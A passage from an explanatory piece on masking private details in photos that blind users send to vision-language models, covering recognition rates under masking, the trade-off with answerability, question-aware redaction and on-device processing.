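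Masking also takes away information that users need. The open model Qwen2.5-VL recognised the private object in 81% of the FiG-Priv photos with nothing covered, 65% with only the high-risk details covered, and 15% with the whole object covered. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues also gave three models questions typical of blind users. The models judged 11% more of them answerable when the system covered only the risky details than when it covered the whole object.

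That comparison favors masking, because the researchers chose questions that didn't require high-risk details. "Is this letter for me or my wife?" would not have qualified, since the answer depends on a name. They list the medication on a doctor's prescription as a private detail, along with the name, employer, job, phone number and email address on a business card. A user who photographs either one probably wants to read those details. The researchers suggest letting users choose how much to mask.

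An app could also decide what to cover based on the user's question, in line with the approach of Zaree and colleagues. Gurari and colleagues trained models to predict from the photo and the question whether someone was asking about private content. The best model did far better than guessing but still made many mistakes. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also wanted redaction, along with processing on the phone itself and guarantees that companies wouldn't keep their pictures. Processing on the phone matters because a masking system has to read a name before it can cover it, and if it reads the name on a company's server, the company has received it anyway.

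Masking mostly protects details in a photo from the company or whoever sees the photo next. It can keep R. Tanner's address out of the visitor's upload, but only if the visitor turns it on, and someone who wants to know where the nurse lives would leave it off.
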